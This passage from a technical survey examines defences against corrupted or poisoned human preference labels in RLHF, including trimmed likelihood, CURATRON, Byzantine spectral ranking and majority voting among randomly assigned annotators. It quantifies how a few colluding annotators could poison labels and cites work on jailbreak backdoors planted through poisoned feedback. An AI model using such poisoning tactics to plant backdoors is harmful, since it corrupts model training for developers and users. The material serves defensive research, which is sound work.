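In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for the older approach, in which a developer fits a reward model and then a policy. They call their corruption model Huber contamination, but their attacker inspects the finished dataset and then rewrites up to $\varepsilon N$ records of their choice, both content and label. In the earlier table of corruption models, this is nasty noise, which includes chosen flips.

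Their method fits the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the parameters and the subset $S$ of $(1-\varepsilon)N$ comparisons that together make the labels most probable:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i).$$

Since the attacker may also have altered the content of the comparisons, the algorithm first rescales the features and filters out extreme ones. In practice it then alternates between fitting a reward model and keeping the comparisons that the model fits best. In two of its three versions, it also considers every reward model that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and chooses a policy that does well even under an unfavourable model from this set.

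Trimmed likelihood closely resembles the high-loss removal that failed in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The guarantee avoids masking by assuming that honest comparisons outnumber corrupted ones where it matters. This assumption has three versions, each with a different bound on the reward that the final policy loses. In the table, $H$ is the number of steps in each recorded behaviour, $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is a constant of the preference model. Better coverage means a larger $\xi$ or a smaller $\alpha$ or $\nu$.

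| What the comparisons must cover | Order of the lost reward |
|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space ($\xi$) | $\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ |
| The directions that distinguish the target policy from the recorded behaviour ($\alpha$) | $H^2d\kappa\sqrt{\alpha\varepsilon}+H^{5/4}d^{3/4}(\alpha\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ |
| The direction of the target policy's average features ($\nu$) | $\nu\kappa H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

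Cutting the corruption from 1% to 0.01% reduces the first bound by a factor of roughly 100, the third by 10, and the slowest-shrinking term of the second by only about 3.

The first condition is demanding because the theorem requires $\xi\ge5\varepsilon$. If a chatbot's answer counts as a single step with features of length at most 1, $\xi$ can't exceed $4/d$, even when the comparisons are spread perfectly evenly. With the 384 text features that Yang and colleagues used, this limits $\varepsilon$ to about 0.2%. In the example of A and B, where the feature difference has length 1, $\xi$ is at most 0.02, so the theorem covers 4 flips in 1,000, but the attacker made 12. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to later work.

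### Use the structure of a ranking

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) cleans the comparisons before training. It arranges $n$ responses in a table whose entries are the probabilities that one response beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each entry are a difference between two rewards, so the table of log-odds has rank 2 and its entries largely determine one another. An attacker who changes a few entries breaks this pattern, and robust principal component analysis can separate the low-rank table from the scattered changes.

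The attacker may choose the entries and change them by any amount, so the guarantee does cover selection. The paper advertises that it tolerates a number of corrupted results per response that grows in proportion to $n$. The constant is small, though. The number of corrupted entries in any row must stay below

$$\frac{n}{512\,\mu^2 r},$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\mu$ measures how unevenly the table's information is spread over its rows. Since $\mu$ is never below 1 and $r$ is 2, the limit is at most $n/1024$. With 1,000 responses the theorem allows no corruption at all, and with 10,000 it allows at most nine corrupted opponents per response.

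A per-row limit is poorly suited to promotion and demotion attacks, which concentrate on one response. The basic algorithm also requires a complete table. A second algorithm fills in missing entries, but language-model datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so most of the table would be empty.

### Use who cast each vote

All the methods so far treat a comparison as an anonymous record. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) also uses each voter's identity. Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, while "Byzantine" voters collude and know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. The learner decides in advance which voters will judge which pairs.

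For each item, the algorithm has a random group of voters compare it with all of its assigned opponents. For every way of splitting those opponents into two sets, it measures how strongly each voter favoured one set over the other. Some honest voters will be far from the median by chance, so the algorithm removes distant voters only if there are more of them than chance would explain. It then ranks the items using the remaining votes. A dishonest voter who votes enough like the honest ones to avoid removal can do little harm.

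This works as long as fewer than half of the voters are dishonest. If half or more are, no algorithm can succeed with probability above one half for every set of true scores, because the dishonest voters can vote as honest voters would if the scores were different. Without the filter, Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, fails when even a small fixed share of voters always pick the worse item, however many votes it collects.

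The guarantee requires many votes on each pair. If a share $(1-\eta)/2$ of the voters is dishonest and no item has more than $D$ opponents, the proof requires at least $18D/\eta^2$ votes per pair. With 100 items and 10% dishonest voters, that is more than 1,200 votes per pair, whereas the annotators of *HelpSteer3-Preference* gave three to five. Such proofs tend to have pessimistic constants, and the method may need far fewer votes in practice. But it still needs many people to judge the same items, and it can't compare voters whose work doesn't overlap.

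### An attacker who sees each label before flipping it

Some developers collect comparisons while the model is learning. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies such a setting. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner tries a behaviour and an annotator compares it with a fixed reference. The attacker sees the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most $C$ labels in total.

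A flip does the most damage when the learner knows little about the features involved. The method therefore computes an uncertainty score $u$ for each comparison and weights it by $\min(1,\chi/u)$, where $\chi$ is a fixed cap. It sets the weight before the annotator answers, so the attacker's choice can't affect it. Each flip then adds at most $\chi$ to the estimation error, so $C$ flips add at most $\chi C$. The learner widens its range of plausible rewards by that amount.

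For a learner that cares about average reward, the total reward lost over all rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt T+\frac{dC}{\kappa},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. If $C$ stays fixed, the loss per round goes to zero. If the attacker can flip a fixed share of the labels, $C$ grows with $T$ and the loss per round doesn't disappear. A learner that cares only about its worst outcomes is more exposed. If it looks at the worst tenth, the second term is ten times as large, while the first grows only by a factor of about three.

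Ni and Lai tested the method on a small problem with nine options, 6,000 rounds and 20 flips, counting the worst fifth of outcomes. The total loss was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that also allowed for flips but weighted all comparisons equally. They acknowledge that a learner that ignores the possibility of flips can lose less than either over this number of rounds, but its estimates were no longer trustworthy. With 80 flips, its range of plausible rewards failed to contain the truth throughout the run in every trial.

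### Why some error always remains

The bounds above all leave an error that depends on the attacker's budget, as expected from the error floors for chosen flips. In the example of A and B, the attack left the same labels that honest annotators would have left if they preferred B by 16 to 4. A method working from those labels would give A the same probability in both cases, so its estimate would be at least 30 percentage points from the honest share in one of them.

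*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this argument for data with numerical rewards. In a dataset covering $m$ situations, at least one has no more than $1/m$ of the records. An attacker who can corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the whole dataset and targets only that situation can therefore corrupt a fraction $m\varepsilon$ of its records. With $d$ features and $H$ decision steps, the unavoidable loss is of order $dH\varepsilon$, even if the attacker changes only rewards and the developer chooses how to spread an infinitely large dataset over the situations. Robustness becomes impossible in the worst case once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 features at 1% corruption.

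They also prove that every algorithm needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$ when the data do not cover everything. Their result concerns rewards, not preferences, but it suggests that the need for a budget in Trim-K and similar methods is not just a flaw in their design.

To do better, a developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as trusted labels or facts about how the labels were collected.

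### Collect labels so that a few people can't control them

Wu and colleagues recommend recruiting many annotators, giving each a small part of the data, and taking the majority of several votes on each comparison. They cite the dataset with only 70 annotators, 4 of whom could corrupt nearly 6% of the labels.

Suppose five different annotators, drawn at random from the 70, judge each comparison. The chance that at least three of them are among the four dishonest ones is

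$$\frac{\binom43\binom{66}{2}+\binom44\binom{66}{1}}{\binom{70}{5}}=\frac{8{,}646}{12{,}103{,}014}\approx0.07\%.$$

In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the four would hold a majority on about 71 with five annotators per comparison, whereas they would decide about 5,700 with one. The developer pays for five times as many labels in return. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) explains that Anthropic's public dataset used only one annotator per comparison, who chose the prompt and ranked the two responses.

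The 0.07% figure understates what the four can do, because they don't need a majority of their own when honest annotators disagree. The table shows by how many percentage points they reduce the share of labels that favour A if all four always vote for B.

| Honest annotators who prefer A | Loss for A, one annotator | Loss for A, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| 95% | 5.4 | 0.7 |
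| 73% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 6.0 |

Voting nearly eliminates the attack's effect on clear-cut comparisons. On close ones, the dishonest annotators change more labels with voting than without it, because a single vote often decides the result. A still keeps a larger lead with voting. At 73% honest support, A has 82% of the majority labels after the attack, compared with 69% of single labels.

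All of this depends on random assignment. If annotators could choose their own comparisons, the four could arrange for three of them to label the same ones. With equal workloads they would control up to 9.5% of the dataset, more than the 5.7% they control with one label per comparison. Letting annotators choose the prompts, as Anthropic did, has a similar drawback, because a dishonest annotator can steer every conversation to the target subject.

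Someone other than the developer may assign the work. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a paper on training language models with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, reports that an outside partner allocated the tasks to 70 annotators. A dishonest employee at such a partner could send the comparisons about one product to the same few people. The developer can avoid this by drawing the assignments at random and checking afterwards that the partner followed them.

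Recruiting more people helps against bribery, since four bribed annotators out of 700 would produce only 0.6% of the labels. It helps less against fake accounts, because a platform open enough to attract many annotators may also admit many fakes. The 70 annotators in *Safe RLHF* were the candidates, out of about 200, who passed an assessment.

Ordinary quality control may not catch an annotator who lies selectively. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a safety dataset, reports that a separate team reviewed each annotated pair and that agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Even then, about 10% disagreement was normal, so an annotator who lied in 5% of their comparisons, all on one subject, would hardly stand out.

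Keeping the individual votes lets the developer better estimate the budget for a method like Trim-K. One dishonest voter can produce a false 3–2 result, but a false 4–1 result takes at least two and a false 5–0 result at least three. With 4 dishonest annotators among 70, about 26% of comparisons have at least one dishonest voter, but only 2.3% have two or more. If the developer drops every comparison decided by 3–2, the number of false labels is unlikely to be much above 2.3% of the comparisons collected. The dishonest annotators can still get an honest 4–1 result dropped by making it 3–2, and Trim-K's bound doesn't account for these missing comparisons because it covers only flipped labels.
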